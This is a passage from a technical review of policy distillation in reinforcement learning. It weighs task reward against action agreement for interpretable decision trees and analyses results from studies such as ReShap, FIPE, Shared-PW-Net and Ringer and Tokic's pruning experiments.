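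When computed on the reference policy's states, the measure shows how much reward isolated deviations would lose if the reference policy corrected them. This helps explain a policy by separating the misdescribed decisions that matter from those that don't, but it can't predict the return of a tree that will choose the actions itself. For the driver who never gets back on the road, the measure would be 0.01 points per step, or 1 point per drive, while the true gap is 37.2 points. Dispoto and colleagues address this by proving a lower bound on the simple policy's performance that combines the advantage with a second term for the policies' similarity.

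If a simulator can restart from any state, an evaluator can directly estimate the reward lost when the policies disagree. From a state where they disagree, the evaluator runs the simulator once with the tree's action and once with the reference policy's action, using the same random events and letting the reference policy finish both episodes. The estimate is the difference between the two returns, averaged over several repetitions. For deterministic policies, no reward is lost in states where the actions match, so at 95% agreement only 50 of 1,000 states need testing.

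### Where Q-weighted disagreement fails

Without such a simulator, one has to use Q-values learned by a network. These are likely to be least accurate for actions the reference policy rarely takes and states it rarely visits, and the measure depends on these. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that average Q-values over all actions need them to be accurate everywhere.

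One study tested the consequences on four simulated robot tasks: stacking cubes, turning a tap, inserting a peg and hammering a nail. In each task, a policy learned to copy recorded demonstrations, with some states weighted more heavily than others. One set of weights was the difference between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value over all actions. The study's own weights came from a second network, which learned to make the robot fail by adding small disturbances to its actions. By this standard, a state is critical if a small disturbance there makes failure much more likely.

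| Weights | Average success rate over the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Equal | 48.5% |
| Best minus average Q-value | 46.0% |
| Effect of the worst small disturbance | 61.5% |

On average, the Q-value weights did slightly worse than no weights, though they helped on two of the four tasks. Ciftci and colleagues explain that a state can be sensitive to arbitrary actions without being sensitive to the small errors an imitating policy makes. This criticism also applies to VIPER's weights, because they depend on the worst available action. It applies less to Q-weighted disagreement, which uses the action the interpretable policy chooses, but inaccurate Q-values would still distort that measure.

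Disturbance weights didn't help on every task. In peg insertion, they gave a success rate of 25%, compared with 26% for equal weights. The original policy was already fairly accurate in that task's critical states, so there was little error to correct by weighting them more heavily.

If no Q-values are available, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) offers a substitute. With rewards between 0 and 1, a disagreement can't lose more reward than the number of steps left, so one can multiply the total variation between the policies by that number. This correctly treats early errors as potentially more serious than late ones. But it counts every disagreement as if it could lose all the remaining reward, so it assigns a large loss to a harmless difference early in an episode.

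Even with perfect Q-values, Q-weighted disagreement ignores disagreements that don't reduce reward. For example, it is zero when the two policies send the delivery robot down different corridors of equal length. When the interpretable policy corrects one of the network's mistakes, the disagreement counts as negative and can cancel real losses elsewhere. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar objection to VIPER's loss, which favours actions with high reward and does not explicitly model fidelity to the original policy. So when the purpose is explanation, Q-weighted disagreement can supplement plain agreement but can't replace it.

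*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a measure that falls between task reward and action agreement. It estimates each policy's value in many states and calculates the root mean squared difference between the two sets of values. This detects a tree that does better than the network from some starting states and worse from others, which a comparison of average returns could miss. The method requires a state space small enough to divide into a grid, and it also can't detect a tree that takes the wrong corridor but earns the same reward.

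### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The argument from the first disagreement fails for continuous actions, because the first disagreement almost always comes at the first step, and the bound then doesn't rule out losing all the reward. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't solve this. A learner given n exact examples of a simple continuous function can get its average error down to about 1/n and still expect to get the exact value wrong everywhere.

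We therefore need a limit on how much a small difference in action can change the reward. Suppose that changing an action changes the interpretable policy's Q-value by at most L times the size of the change. Then the gap in value between the two policies is at most L times the sum of their action differences over an episode, measured in the states the reference policy visits. If L = 10 and the average difference is 0.01, the gap over 100 steps is at most 10 points.

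The difficulty is that L can be enormous. Suppose a system multiplies any deviation by 1.05 at each step and the policy doesn't correct it. A deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.13 after 100 steps and to 17 after 200. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that growth at this rate can occur even in systems that look safe. They construct tasks where the error in execution is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on the reference policy's states, until it reaches a ceiling. Their result makes these assumptions:

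- The reference policy is deterministic and smooth, so its actions change gradually with the state.
- The system is smooth and stable, both on its own and under the reference policy, so the effects of a disturbance die out.
- The imitating policy learns only from recordings of the reference policy and doesn't know how the system responds to actions.
- The imitating policy is also smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds at most random noise that is the same in every state.

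The proof uses two systems that can't be reliably told apart from the recordings. Each has its own reference policy, which keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing is safe in both systems but doesn't copy either reference policy. A policy that imitates the recordings well can destabilise the system it controls.

This is a worst case. The theorem covers linear policies but not ordinary decision trees with a constant action in each leaf, because a tree's action jumps at every threshold and so isn't smooth. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system may be unstable, exponential growth can occur with any kind of policy that learns only from recordings. Balancing a pole is an unstable task in this sense, because a pole left alone falls over. Ordinary imitation does work well if the reference policy keeps the system stable and its recordings cover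 a wide enough range of states.

Measurements suggest that growing errors are common. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked the effects of action errors from individual states in systems trained by imitation. Few states were clearly stable, and errors often grew in the states where the researchers could determine a growth rate. The rate varied by state. It also depended on how long the researchers tracked the errors, which grew at first and then levelled off. An exponential formula fitted to the first few steps would therefore overestimate the loss in a long episode.

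Robot policies often use action chunking, in which they choose several actions at once and carry them out before looking at the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as fast as 2^T in ordinary imitation, and that predicting the reference policy's actions from past states reduces this growth. A policy that acts on delayed information gets the same reduction as one that uses chunks, because reacting less to the latest state also means reacting less to the latest error.

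### When interaction with the environment helps

Whether an interactive method such as DAgger or VIPER is worthwhile depends largely on whether the interpretable policy could copy the reference policy exactly.

If it could, recordings may be enough. Foster and colleagues consider a deterministic reference policy that is one of N candidate policies, and choose the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. With n recorded episodes and returns between 0 and R, the value gap is, with 95% probability, at most

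8R × ln(40N) ÷ n.

With a million candidates and returns of up to 100 points, 1,400 episodes would guarantee a gap of at most about 10 points. The number of steps matters only if it changes the maximum return. Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the candidates, no interactive method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. One exception is a policy with separate rules for each time step, which can benefit from interaction.

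This is consistent with Kohler and colleagues' finding that DAgger produced better small policies than behaviour cloning. A tree with 15 leaves usually can't copy a network exactly, so the main assumption fails, and the only way to find out which of the tree's errors reduce reward is to run it.

Viano and colleagues study a case closer to this. They assume that the learner can represent the reference policy's Q-values but perhaps not the policy itself. This can happen if the policy chooses between equally good actions in a complicated pattern that the Q-values don't contain. They also assume that the set of actions is finite and that the learner can query the reference policy in the states it visits but never sees the rewards.

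OVI, the method of Viano and colleagues, starts from the performance difference lemma. The true Q-values are unknown, so OVI searches a set of candidate Q-functions for the one under which the learner does worst relative to the reference policy. It then shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function, and repeats. They prove that the number of queries depends on the size of the set of Q-functions and not on how complicated the reference policy is. The learner has to query the reference policy interactively, because with recordings alone, some tasks with only two steps and two candidate Q-functions need a number of episodes that grows in proportion to the number of states.

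The OVI experiments used four standard control tasks, including CartPole. The reference network had 64 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI kept a high return even with 2. These learners were small networks, not trees. The policy that the theory covers would also be hard to read, because it is an average of many policies with separate rules for each time step. We therefore don't yet know whether OVI would have the same advantage with interpretable policies.

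In a separate artificial task, Viano and colleagues measured how much each learner's episodes differed from the reference policy's. DAgger's episodes gradually became more like the reference policy's, but its return improved slowly. OVI's return approached the reference policy's much faster, even though its episodes stayed as different from the reference policy's as they were at the start.

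## Studies that measured both reward and action agreement

Several studies report return and agreement for the same interpretable policies, and the policy that best matches the network is often not the one that earns the most. Such a conflict has four main explanations:

- The policy with higher agreement makes fewer errors, but costlier ones.
- The reference policy is weak, so some departures from it raise the return.
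- The agreement score comes from states that the interpretable policy seldom meets when it is in control.
- The difference in return or in agreement is due to chance.

Few of the studies collected enough data to decide between these.

### Three games and three kinds of interpretable policy

The most recent example is ReShap, a distillation method that Qian and colleagues published in 2026. They tested it on LunarLander, which has 4 actions, and on the Atari video games MsPacman (9 actions) and RoadRunner (18 actions). In each game they trained one network with each of the standard algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. They fitted three kinds of interpretable policy to each network's recorded states and actions: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the state's features for every action and takes the action with the highest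 sum. The linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number.

The returns, as percentages of the network's own return, were as follows:

| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
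| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The conflict between the measures is clearest for the DQN in LunarLander. The tree chose the same action as the DQN in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%, but the regression earned more than four times as much reward as the tree.

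This is probably partly because the network was weak. Qian and colleagues count it among the weaker ones. It earned half as much as the regression, and even excellent LunarLander policies rarely average more than 300 points, so it is unlikely to have averaged more than about 150. A policy that acted differently could therefore do much better. But a weak network doesn't guarantee a gain, since the A2C network was also weak and both the tree and the logistic regression earned only about half of its return.

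It also doesn't explain why the tree did so badly. The tree differed from the DQN network in 22% of states, which is far too many for the bounds on the value gap to rule anything out. Perhaps its errors lost more reward than the regression's, or took the lander into states where the tree had little training data. Restarting the simulator from some of the states where each policy disagreed with the network would show how much reward those disagreements lost. Qian and colleagues didn't do this, and they compared the returns without confidence intervals, so chance may account for some of the difference.

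The linear regression failed for the simpler reason that it can average the numbers of different actions. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the network fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts a number close to 2 and fires the main engine, which the network never does in those states. Qian and colleagues report that such errors add up during an episode until the lander crashes.

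The table doesn't show which linear policy performed worst, because each percentage is relative to a different network's return. For example, if the PPO network averaged 250 points and the DQN network 44, their linear policies would both have averaged about −646. The trees printed in the paper stop after three levels, but the scores are for the full trees, so following a printed LunarLander tree by hand may lead to a different action than the full tree would give.

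### Networks that take only one action

The table leaves out the A2C networks for MsPacman and RoadRunner because each repeated one action at every step. The MsPacman network took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the RoadRunner network took action 4 in all 278,159.

A network that always takes the same action is trivial to copy. The fitted tree is a single leaf and the linear regression is a constant, and both have 100% agreement with the network and the same expected return. Qian and colleagues omitted logistic regression because it cannot be fitted to only one action. They rightly treat these results as uninformative.

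The results could still mislead someone who pooled many experiments to find out whether agreement predicts return. The two networks would contribute four perfect scores on both measures, making the measures look more closely related than they are. Counting how often the network takes each action before fitting anything is enough to detect this problem.

The way Qian and colleagues ran the networks may be part of the cause. An A2C network learns a probability for every action, but their recordings are deterministic. A network that slightly prefers one action everywhere would repeat that action throughout such a recording, even if it would vary its actions when sampling from its probabilities.

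### Training on 36 states

An earlier preprint by two of the same researchers, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, appeared in October 2025. It covers the same two Atari games, the same three algorithms and the same kinds of interpretable policy. The main difference is in the training states, which the researchers chose as follows:

1. For each recorded state, calculate how much each of its 16 features contributed to the network's choice. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team.
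2. Sort the resulting lists of contributions into as many clusters as the game has actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose list is most nearly equidistant from the two centres.
4. Label this state with the action the network takes there.

Each interpretable policy had one training state per pair of actions, which gave 36 states for MsPacman's nine actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18. These states are meant to lie where the network switches from one action to another, so they should be enough to locate the boundaries between actions. ReShap instead trains on every recorded state, and one leaf of its MsPacman tree for the PPO network holds 76,141 of them.

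In the preprint, a logistic regression for MsPacman agreed with the PPO network in 82.9% of states but had a low return. A tree for RoadRunner agreed with the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but earned slightly more than the network did.

These results are harder to interpret than the LunarLander pair, where both policies imitated the same network. Here the game, the network and the kind of interpretable policy all differ, so 82.9% agreement may not be better than 54.7%. The PPO network's labels in MsPacman include only four of the nine actions, and if one of these was very common, a policy that always took it might also have scored well. In RoadRunner, 54.7% agreement could be far above chance, and some of the 18 combinations of joystick and button may have nearly the same effect. However, the RoadRunner tree shows that a policy can differ from its network in almost half of states without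 losing any reward overall.

Comparing the preprint with ReShap may not show what the larger training set achieved, because the networks also seem to have changed. In the preprint, the A2C network for RoadRunner took at least five different actions in the 153 training states, whereas ReShap's took the same action in all 278,159. Either the researchers trained a new network or they changed how it chose its actions. To isolate the effect of the training states, they would have to distil the same networks on both sets of states.

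### Squared error in Car Racing

Similar conflicts appear in studies from before 2025. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) extended the prototype wrapper of Kenny, Tucker and Shah. The new version, Shared-PW-Net, learns the example states during training instead of relying on people to choose them, and can use the same example for several actions.

A learned prototype is at first only a list of numbers, so the program replaces it with the closest recorded state to give people something to look at. Shared-PW-Net does this repeatedly during training. For comparison, Borzillo and colleagues also built two simpler wrappers with learned prototypes. One makes the replacement only at the end of training, and the other makes it repeatedly. They tested every policy with 15 random seeds and 30 episodes per seed:

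| Policy | Car Racing: return | Car Racing: mean squared error | Pong: return | Pong: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |
| Original wrapper | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.93% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.08% |
| Simple wrapper, replacement at the end | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.84% |
| Simple wrapper, repeated replacement | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.73% |

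In Car Racing, the two simple wrappers earned nearly the same return, although one had about 120 times the squared error of the other. The larger error, 343.80, means that wrapper's actions were typically off by about 18.5. Steering in this game runs from −1 to 1, and the accelerator and brake from 0 to 1, so the wrapper must have produced actions far outside the permitted range. The simulator probably treats an accelerator value of 18 as full throttle. If so, most of the error had no effect on the car. Researchers who measure squared error should first limit both policies' actions to the permitted range.

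Policies with almost the same error also had very different returns. Borzillo and colleagues tried several settings for Shared-PW-Net. One version, with eight prototypes and random starting values, had a mean squared error of 2.77 and a return of 214.30, while the simple wrapper with an error of 2.88 had a return of 111.97.

The spread between runs may make this weaker evidence against squared error as a predictor of return. The error of 2.77 has a standard deviation of 2.19, so a few bad runs may have raised the average while most runs produced policies that copied the network well and drove well. The simple wrapper's error has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so it was about equally bad every time. Plotting each run's error against its return would show whether the two are unrelated.

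### Agreement in Pong

In Pong, the original wrapper and Shared-PW-Net have almost the same action agreement, but the original wrapper earned 1.22 points less than the network and Shared-PW-Net earned 1.09 points more. If the seeds are independent, the difference between the two wrappers is about 11 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Shared-PW-Net figure comes from the best of eight settings, which is a reason for caution. The average over all eight is about 12.5, still well above the original wrapper and slightly above the network. A perfect score in Pong is 21, so the network had a lot of room for improvement, and a weak reference policy is a plausible explanation for why Shared-PW-Net scored higher.

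Across the eight settings, agreement ranges from 86.75% to 88.81%, and its correlation with return is 0.42. With only eight points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with both a strong relationship and none.

### Two StarCraft II battles

*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2023, has the widest contrast between two tasks. Its method, FIPE, rewards success and penalises departures from the reference policy. The researchers tested it in the strategy game StarCraft II, on maps where a team of soldiers called marines fights a computer-controlled team of the same size. The map 3m has three marines on each side, and 8m has eight.

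They compared FIPE with DAgger and VIPER, using trees for all three methods. They also combined FIPE with two other kinds of policy. A nearest-neighbour policy looks up the most similar recorded states and copies the action taken there. A support vector machine draws boundaries between actions with the help of selected training states, and is arguably not very readable. They trained each policy ten times and tested it in 20 games each time:

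| Policy | 3m: agreement | 3m: reward | 3m: games won | 8m: agreement | 8m: reward | 8m: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 17.0 | 77.2% | 76.7% | 11.8 | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 16.9 | 77.8% | 76.5% | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 18.5 | 87.7% | 79.1% | 12.9 | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 19.3 | 94.4% | 77.4% | 17.1 | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 18.3 | 86.2% | 76.9% | 18.4 | 78.8% |

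On the 8m map, agreement is almost useless for choosing a policy. The support vector machine and the VIPER tree differ by only 0.4 percentage points in agreement, but one won 78.8% of its games and the other 0.7%. Among the three FIPE policies, reward falls as agreement rises.

The differences in games won are unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the extreme case where each of the ten trained copies either won all its games or lost them all, the FIPE support vector machine's lead over the FIPE tree would be almost three standard errors. The differences in agreement are so small that chance could easily have changed how the methods ranked.

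On the 3m map, action agreement and reward rank the policies in the same order, except for the FIPE tree and the support vector machine, which have similar scores on both measures. The correlation between agreement and reward is 0.95 on 3m and 0.18 on 8m. With only five policies, the confidence interval for 8m runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, so the two correlations may differ less than they appear to.

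A likely reason for the contrast is that agreement varies by 26 percentage points on 3m but by less than 3 on 8m. When all the policies have nearly the same agreement, other differences between them determine the result, even if a large increase in agreement would have helped them all.

The same agreement percentage may also mean a much larger departure from the network's joint plan on 8m than on 3m, because 8m has more marines. If the score counts each marine's action separately and errors are independent, 77% agreement means that all three marines on 3m act as the network would in 46% of time steps, while all eight on 8m do so in only 12%.

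The researchers blame VIPER's poor result on its weights, which they argue make it discard too many states in a complex battle and then fail in rare situations. This would fit the 8m results, because rare failures barely lower average agreement. But they don't report agreement in rare situations, so the explanation remains untested. On 3m, VIPER has lower agreement than DAgger but practically the same reward, as one would expect of a method that ignores harmless disagreements.

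It is also unclear which states the agreement scores cover. The formula averages over the states the network visits, but the description mentions the 20 rounds of interaction used for testing. The interpretable policy might have chosen the actions in those rounds.

### Mountain Car

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is another case where the measures broadly agree. The researchers trained a DQN to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, then distilled it into ordinary trees and soft trees with two to nine levels. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a weighted sum of all the inputs, which determines the probability of taking the right-hand branch.

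One study measured agreement on a grid of 10,000 states (100 positions by 100 velocities). For ordinary trees, agreement rose with every additional level, and trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly exceeded the network's return. Among soft trees, the five-level tree had the highest agreement and the return closest to the network's.

This worked even though the grid covers the state space more evenly than the car does. Every episode starts with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, so it may never reach some states on the grid, such as moving at full speed at the far left. A tree could score badly on the grid because of errors in these states and still drive well. The study is an easy test for agreement because it compares only trees of different sizes distilled from the same data, and a larger tree has a better chance of improving everywhere at once.

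By contrast, the third measure (the difference between the two policies' values in many starting states) changed little with the number of levels and grew slightly for the deeper ordinary trees.

### The Mario trees

Bewley cites two older studies to argue that agreement and return are different goals, but both are weaker evidence than they first seem.

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network for a Mario game into soft trees, training each tree to match the network's action probabilities as closely as possible. They examined the weights at each branching point to see which parts of the scene led to which actions. According to Bewley's reading notes, *Weekly Readings #14* (2020), the game supplies each scene as a 10 by 10 grid, with a number in each cell for the kind of object there, so the weights can be drawn as a heat map over the scene.

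According to the notes, deeper trees were only slightly better. Going from six to seven levels doubled the tree's size without increasing reward. Bewley considers this a clear illustration of the difference between optimising for agreement and optimising for return.

Showing that requires knowing how agreement changed between six and seven levels, but Bewley gives only the reward. If agreement rose while the reward stayed the same, he is right. If agreement levelled off too, the two measures moved together, and the likely problem is that soft trees of this size couldn't copy the network any better. Taken alone, the trees' 30% shortfall in reward could come from a poor fit, a few errors that lost a lot of reward, or covariate shift.

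### The driving trees

In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted trees to two hand-written driving policies in simulated traffic. One policy was itself a tree with 39 leaves, so a fitted tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can reproduce, and agreement with it never rose above about 97.5%.

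Eleven cars drove around each of five tracks, choosing among five levels of acceleration. The researchers fitted the trees to 125,000 recorded decisions, measured agreement on held-out data, and then let the trees control all the cars for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They counted a collision or a complete standstill as a failure.

Bewley and colleagues found that trees with higher agreement on recorded data generally drove better. Trees without information about junctions had lower agreement and drove poorly, as did trees trained only on the smallest track, which apparently offered too little variety. The two measures diverged only among the good trees, where medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest. The researchers were not sure why, but suggested that trees with fewer leaves might change speed less often and drive more smoothly.

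The twofold difference in crashes that Bewley later cited is less impressive in light of the original numbers. The trees that copied the 39-leaf policy averaged only one to two failures per 100 episodes, whether large or moderately pruned. If a medium-sized tree failed five times over all five tracks and a large one failed ten times, the difference of five would have a standard error of about 3.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

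Most of the disagreements were harmless. With 11 cars and 1,000 steps per episode, 100 full episodes contain 1.1 million decisions. At 99.9% agreement, the largest trees would differ from the original policy on about 1,100 of these, but at most a couple of failures followed. The largest driving trees did well on both measures, so they are a poor example of high agreement with bad results.

### Which explanations the data support

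| Conflict | Costly errors | Weak reference policy | Unsuitable states | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN: tree and logistic regression | Possible for the tree | Likely for the regression | Unknown | Possible |
| RoadRunner, DQN: tree with 54.7% agreement | Unlikely | Possible | Unknown | Possible |
| Car Racing: two simple wrappers | Doesn't explain their equal returns | Unlikely | Less likely than errors outside the permitted range | Unlikely |
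| Pong: two wrappers with 88% to 89% agreement | Possible for the original wrapper | Likely for Shared-PW-Net | Unknown | Unlikely |
| StarCraft II, 8m: five policies | Likely | Unknown | Possible | Unlikely for reward, possible for agreement |
| Traffic: medium-sized and large trees | Possible | Unknown | Possible | Likely |

The evidence for a weak reference policy is the most direct, because an interpretable policy that reliably earns more reward than the network must be departing from it in helpful ways. Shared-PW-Net did so in Pong, and the logistic regression appears to have done so in LunarLander, though the missing intervals leave that result uncertain. A cleaner test would use the same method to distil several versions of one network, saved at different stages of training. If weakness is the cause, the gain in reward should shrink as the network improves.

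No study in the table measured how much each disagreement reduced reward, so the evidence that some disagreements reduce it a lot is indirect. The strongest evidence comes from the 8m map, where policies with nearly the same agreement won very different numbers of games. Either some of their disagreements did far more damage than others, or the policies behaved differently in states that the agreement score did not cover.

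Deciding between these two possibilities would require agreement scores on the states each policy visits, and none of these studies reports both scores. Shin and colleagues' shooting-game experiment showed that the two can differ greatly. Unsuitable states could therefore have contributed to almost any of the conflicts, and this explanation would also be the easiest to check. The researchers had already run their interpretable policies to measure the return, so they only needed to save the states and compute the reference policy's action in each.

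## Choosing among interpretable policies by size, reward and agreement

A tree small enough to read usually can't copy a network everywhere, so whoever trains it has to accept some disagreements. Suppose a tree for driving a car disagrees with its network in 70 of 1,000 recorded states, and the size limit leaves room for only one more question in the tree. In 60 of these states, the two policies steer a fraction of a degree apart, which doesn't affect the reward. In the other 10, the network brakes and the tree doesn't, so the car crashes. A question that corrects the 60 steering states would raise agreement from 93% to 99% but leave the crashes. One that corrects the 10 braking states would prevent the crashes, though agreement would rise only to 94%.

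### Why reward, agreement and size conflict

Reward and agreement conflict only if the reference policy is suboptimal or the tree is too small to copy it, because an exact copy of an optimal policy has full agreement and the highest possible return.

Both causes seem to appear in the results of Ringer and Tokic, who distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The LunarLander tree outscored its network by 233 to 149, so exact copying would have lowered its return. On HalfCheetah, the tree earned 5,023 and the network 8,898, a gap the researchers attribute to the leaf limit. That is plausible, because the robot has six joints and each leaf holds one fixed combination of torques. Even four settings per joint would make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, four times the maximum number of leaves. Covariate shift may also have lowered the tree's return.

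Keeping a tree small conflicts with maximizing return and agreement, even when the reference policy is perfect. Any tree with 10 leaves can be rewritten as one with 20 that acts the same way, so raising the size limit can't lower the best attainable return or agreement.

A policy that earns a good return can be far smaller than one that copies the original exactly. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shrinks trees for tasks with a complete mathematical model and checks that the value falls by no more than a chosen amount ε. In one example, a robot crosses a hillside to a repair site, avoiding obstacles and sliding downhill in 10% of its moves. An exact copy of the optimal policy takes 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the choice can't matter, such as those the robot never reaches, reduces this to 21. If the chance of success may fall by up to 0.001,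 five nodes are enough, and the tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down.

With ε = 0.01, 30 of their 38 test problems needed at most 15 nodes, and 18 needed only one. In the most extreme case, a model of several processes competing for a shared resource, an exact copy of the controller had 171,373 nodes. All available choices were equally good, so those nodes recorded arbitrary decisions. They are needed to predict that particular controller, but they don't help with the task. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, likewise cut a tree's size by 90% on a problem with 1.5 million states and lost 1% of the optimal performance.

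### Deciding which disagreements to accept

Ordinary distillation treats all disagreements alike, and VIPER weights each state by its worst action. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses the action the tree actually chooses. The task is to decide when a busy language-model service should give lower-quality answers. The aim is to minimise

the sum, over all states, of μ(s) × [Q(s, tree's action) − Q(s, best action)],

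where μ(s) is how often the state occurs and Q is an expected cost, so lower is better. This is a form of Q-weighted disagreement. It works well here because the paper first solves the task mathematically, so the Q-values don't have to come from a learned network. But the tree may reach other states than the reference policy does, so the paper also runs the tree in simulation.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) takes a simpler approach and weights each squared action error according to the return associated with that state and action. If the weight rises with the return, the tree will be most accurate where the reference policy does best. But the return can be high even when the action doesn't matter, and low when it does. Early in a CartPole episode, if the pole is upright, the return is high whichever way the cart moves. Near the end,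 even a decisive push has a low return because few steps remain.

The method from *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, FIPE, includes agreement in the objective itself:

objective = return − η × average of (π(a | s) − π̃(a | s))²,

where π and π̃ are the probabilities that the reference policy and the interpretable policy give to the action. For deterministic policies, the squared difference is 1 where the interpretable policy chooses a different action and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the disagreement rate. The number η then says how many points of return full agreement is worth compared with none.

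Suppose one tree has a return of 18 and disagrees with the network in 10% of states, while another has a return of 19 and disagrees in 30%. With η = 2, they score 17.8 and 18.4, so the second ranks higher. With η = 10, they score 17 and 16, so the first ranks higher. The right η also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were multiplied by ten, η would have to be ten times as large to give the same choice.

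The FIPE paper argues that the penalty doesn't reduce the return, because the disagreement vanishes as the data grow. This is true only if the interpretable policy can copy the reference policy. A small tree's actions will still differ from the reference policy's however much data it is trained on, and η then determines how much return is lost.

### Reward against size

To see how much return a smaller tree loses, one can prune a large tree step by step and test it after each cut. Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of doing this. The most successful on most tasks works as follows:

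1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and keep the cut if the average return is high enough.
4. Otherwise, restore the nodes, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

Whether a return is "high enough" depends mainly on the previous tree's return. Suppose the original tree earns 200, each cut may lower the return by up to 10 points, and the absolute minimum is 120. A tree that earns 160 can then be followed by one that earns 150, and then by one that earns 140. The return can therefore fall far below the original tree's even though each cut stays within the limit.

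On most tasks, the return declined as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply beyond a certain point. The curve was less regular in LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with adjustable engine power:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
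| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves is smaller than the trees with 116 and 126 leaves and earns more reward. It dominates them, meaning it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. Someone who stopped pruning at the first large drop would have missed it.

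Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 100 test episodes, the 32-leaf tree's lead over the 116-leaf tree is more than three standard errors, but its lead over the 33-leaf tree is less than one. The 32-leaf tree also scored best of several similar trees, so its score probably includes some luck. Testing on new episodes would give a fairer estimate.

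Ringer and Tokic didn't measure agreement, so their curves help only with choosing a policy to replace the black box. Size, reward and agreement are all available for the power grid controllers of Dmitruka and Freivalds. Their random forest earned practically the same reward as their single tree, but it agreed less with the network and had 190,628 nodes to the tree's 199, so there is no reason to prefer the forest.

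The position of a tree's questions matters as well as their number. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a network that controls a house's heating by choosing among five power levels. Its inputs are the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and its reward falls with discomfort and electricity costs.

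Trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions were built in two ways. In a full tree, every path has the same number of questions. An asymmetric tree is grown one question at a time, always at the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the network's by KL divergence. In a 14-day test, asymmetric trees with enough questions came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size, so choosing questions to improve agreement also improved reward here. However, two weeks may not include the weather in which a small tree fails.

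### Measuring size and readability

A tree's leaves are easy to count, but as Ringer and Tokic acknowledge, a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure questions. Leaf counts also can't be used to compare a tree with a different kind of policy, such as a linear one.

Kohler and colleagues wanted a measure of interpretability that works for any kind of policy and doesn't require experiments with people. They write each policy as a plain Python program without loops or matrix operations, then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. The time stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

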